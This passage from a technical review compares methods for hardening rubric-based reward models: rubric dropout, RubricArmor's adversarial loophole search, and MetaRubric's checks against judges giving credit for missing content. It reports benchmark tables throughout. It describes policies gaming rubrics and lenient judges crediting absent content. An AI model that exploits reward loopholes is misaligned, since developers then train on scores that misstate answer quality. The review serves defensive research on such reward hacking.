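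The table gives Claude's average scores over steps 400 to 600, on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science.

| Policy | Subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
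| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest medical gain, 3 points for the 4B policy, disappeared when Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated the run with 50% dropout. The second run scored 23.1, level with the policy trained without dropout. A 3-point difference between two runs of the same method makes all the medical gains doubtful. The 8B science gains of 6.4 and 7 points are more convincing because they are larger and appeared at both dropout rates.

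Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The 8B science policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. The 8B medical policies peaked at almost the same score with and without dropout (31.5% and 31.2%), so stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have worked about as well. Finding that peak requires an outside judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

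Dropping one criterion has little effect if another requires nearly the same thing. For example, one prompt is only a question about the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Its rubric has 16 criteria, three of which require the answer to say that the injury becomes less common after about age 5. One of the three also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Dropping each criterion independently with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight, while dropping them as a block with the same probability removes them half the time.

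Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in the six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4B medical policy, where the comparison used the low-scoring repeat run. Averaging both runs of each method reduces that gain to less than 1 point.

Dropout can't add a requirement that the rubric lacks, and it can temporarily remove an essential one. In the chest-pain example, 50% dropout would remove the criterion about calling an ambulance on about half the training steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout, but they did not test this.

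### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that searches for loopholes in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. A language model writes a rubric from the prompt and then tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, if a rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia can still get full marks.

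The attack succeeds if a judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the answer has a serious fault. The language model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without a change.

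On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing deliberately flawed answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote ordinary answers without deliberate faults.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 general prompts. These are the win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

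| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 27.7 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 32.9 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 54.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 40.0 | 31.9 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 | 56.7 | 56.6 |

The uncorrected scores for the last two methods are almost identical, but RubricArmor is ahead by about 1.7 points after either correction. As in Rezaei and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain on AlpacaEval disappears after correcting for length. RubricArmor's gain falls from 11.9 points to 4.7. The remaining gain suggests that closing loopholes helped in ways other than making answers longer. For Qwen3-4B, though, RubricArmor's advantage over the original rubrics on the same measure was only 0.7 points.

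RubricArmor can add missing requirements, such as a check on where Paris is. In practice it mostly rewrote existing criteria, since the average rubric for one benchmark grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. It can repair only the faults that its own attacker finds, and the policy may find others.

### Credit for content that isn't there

A judge can also credit a criterion that nothing in the answer meets. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, call this vacuous credit. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

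Fan and Yoon tested how much the judge's verdicts depend on the required content. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion from 1,000 answers that the judge had credited during training. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The test depends on GPT-5.5 having removed all the relevant content, and the 82.0% applies to these edited answers, not to answers in general. Still, the judges' verdicts evidently depended little on whether the content was present.

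MetaRubric, their training method, asks the judge for three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three counts. An answer that gives the wrong sample size, for instance, contains the required type of information but doesn't satisfy the criterion. The rubric part of the reward is then

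$$R = \min(S, U) \times \frac{1 + Q}{2}$$

where $S$ is the weighted rubric score, $U$ measures how well evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, and $Q$ is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer with $S = 0.9$, $U = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.6$ gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. These checks supply general requirements that the rubric may lack. They are also harder to offset than ordinary criteria, because meeting more criteria can't raise the reward above $U$.

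A smaller part of the reward comes from a test in which a small model uses the answer to respond to multiple-choice questions. Fan and Yoon also pair each prompt with a version that changes one relevant fact, so that the policy must use the details it receives.

Between stages of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails. A language model can also propose clearer wording for a criterion, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision must improve agreement with reference verdicts on 20 other cases and preserve the original meaning, so it can clarify a criterion but can't add a new one.

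The table compares MetaRubric with GRPO and the best of three other training algorithms, none of which changes the rubric. PubMedQA has 500 medical research questions with an answer key. The HealthBench-Hard columns show only the accuracy score.

| Policy | PubMedQA, GRPO | PubMedQA, best alternative | PubMedQA, MetaRubric | HealthBench-Hard, GRPO | HealthBench-Hard, best alternative | HealthBench-Hard, MetaRubric |
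|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

On PubMedQA, the gains over GRPO range from 6 to 20.4 points, but the gains over the best alternative range from 0.2 to 1.8 points, or one to nine questions. Changing the algorithm without changing the rubric achieved most of the improvement. Each result comes from one training run, so the remaining differences could be noise.

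Fan and Yoon also retrained Qwen3-4B using only the final rubric from the first run. The model scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, lower than with either MetaRubric or ordinary GRPO. They suggest that the sequence of rubric changes matters, because criteria that suit a policy late in training may not suit it at the start. The final rubric may also have been no better than the original.

### Who judged the results

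None of the main results for these five methods comes from people comparing the trained policies' answers. Three of the methods had tests in which a model compared whole answers.

| Method | Whole answers compared by a model | Other tests of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard | Human-written rubrics, answer keys |
| *Chasing the Tail* | GPT-4.1, which also wrote the rubrics | Expert-written rubrics |
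| Rubric Dropout | None | Rubrics for other prompts |
| RubricArmor | AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard | Benchmarks with their own criteria |
| MetaRubric | None | Answer key, HealthBench-Hard, dental images |

The comparisons of whole answers are mostly on general requests, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' medical and science policies lost to their starting model when judges saw no rubric. Zhang and colleagues did compare whole medical answers, but they started from a base model that won only 10.8% of its comparisons, and such a model is much easier to improve than one that already gives good answers. Nobody has shown that changing the rubric would prevent the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

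### What a changing rubric costs

Adding criteria at every step requires many model calls. Rezaei and colleagues made three passes over 1,500 prompts, with eight comparisons per prompt in each pass, for a total of 36,000 comparisons before any merging or grading. The comparison model must write additional answers, and the judge has nearly twice as many criteria to check.

RubricArmor needs extra computation only once, before training. A successful round takes at least six model calls, so seven such rounds on each of 2,000 prompts would take 84,000 calls. The actual number is probably lower because the rounds end early for more than half of the prompts. Developers can also reuse the finished rubrics for other policies, whereas criteria drawn from one policy's answers may not suit another.

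A changing rubric makes progress harder to measure. The policy's reward can fall while its answers improve if new criteria target its current weaknesses, or rise just because the latest criteria are easy. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on human-written rubrics that never changed. Developers using a changing rubric need a fixed test like this to know when to stop training.

The model that writes new criteria also misses some errors. RubricArmor uses the same language model to attack the rubric, confirm the faults, repair the criteria and review the repairs. If that model doesn't recognise an error, none of these steps is likely to catch it. In Fan and Yoon's published configuration for HealthBench, GPT-5.4-mini judges the answers, proposes the revisions, reviews them and supplies the reference verdicts. The same model still gave credit in 69.8% of cases after GPT-5.5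 had deleted the required content.
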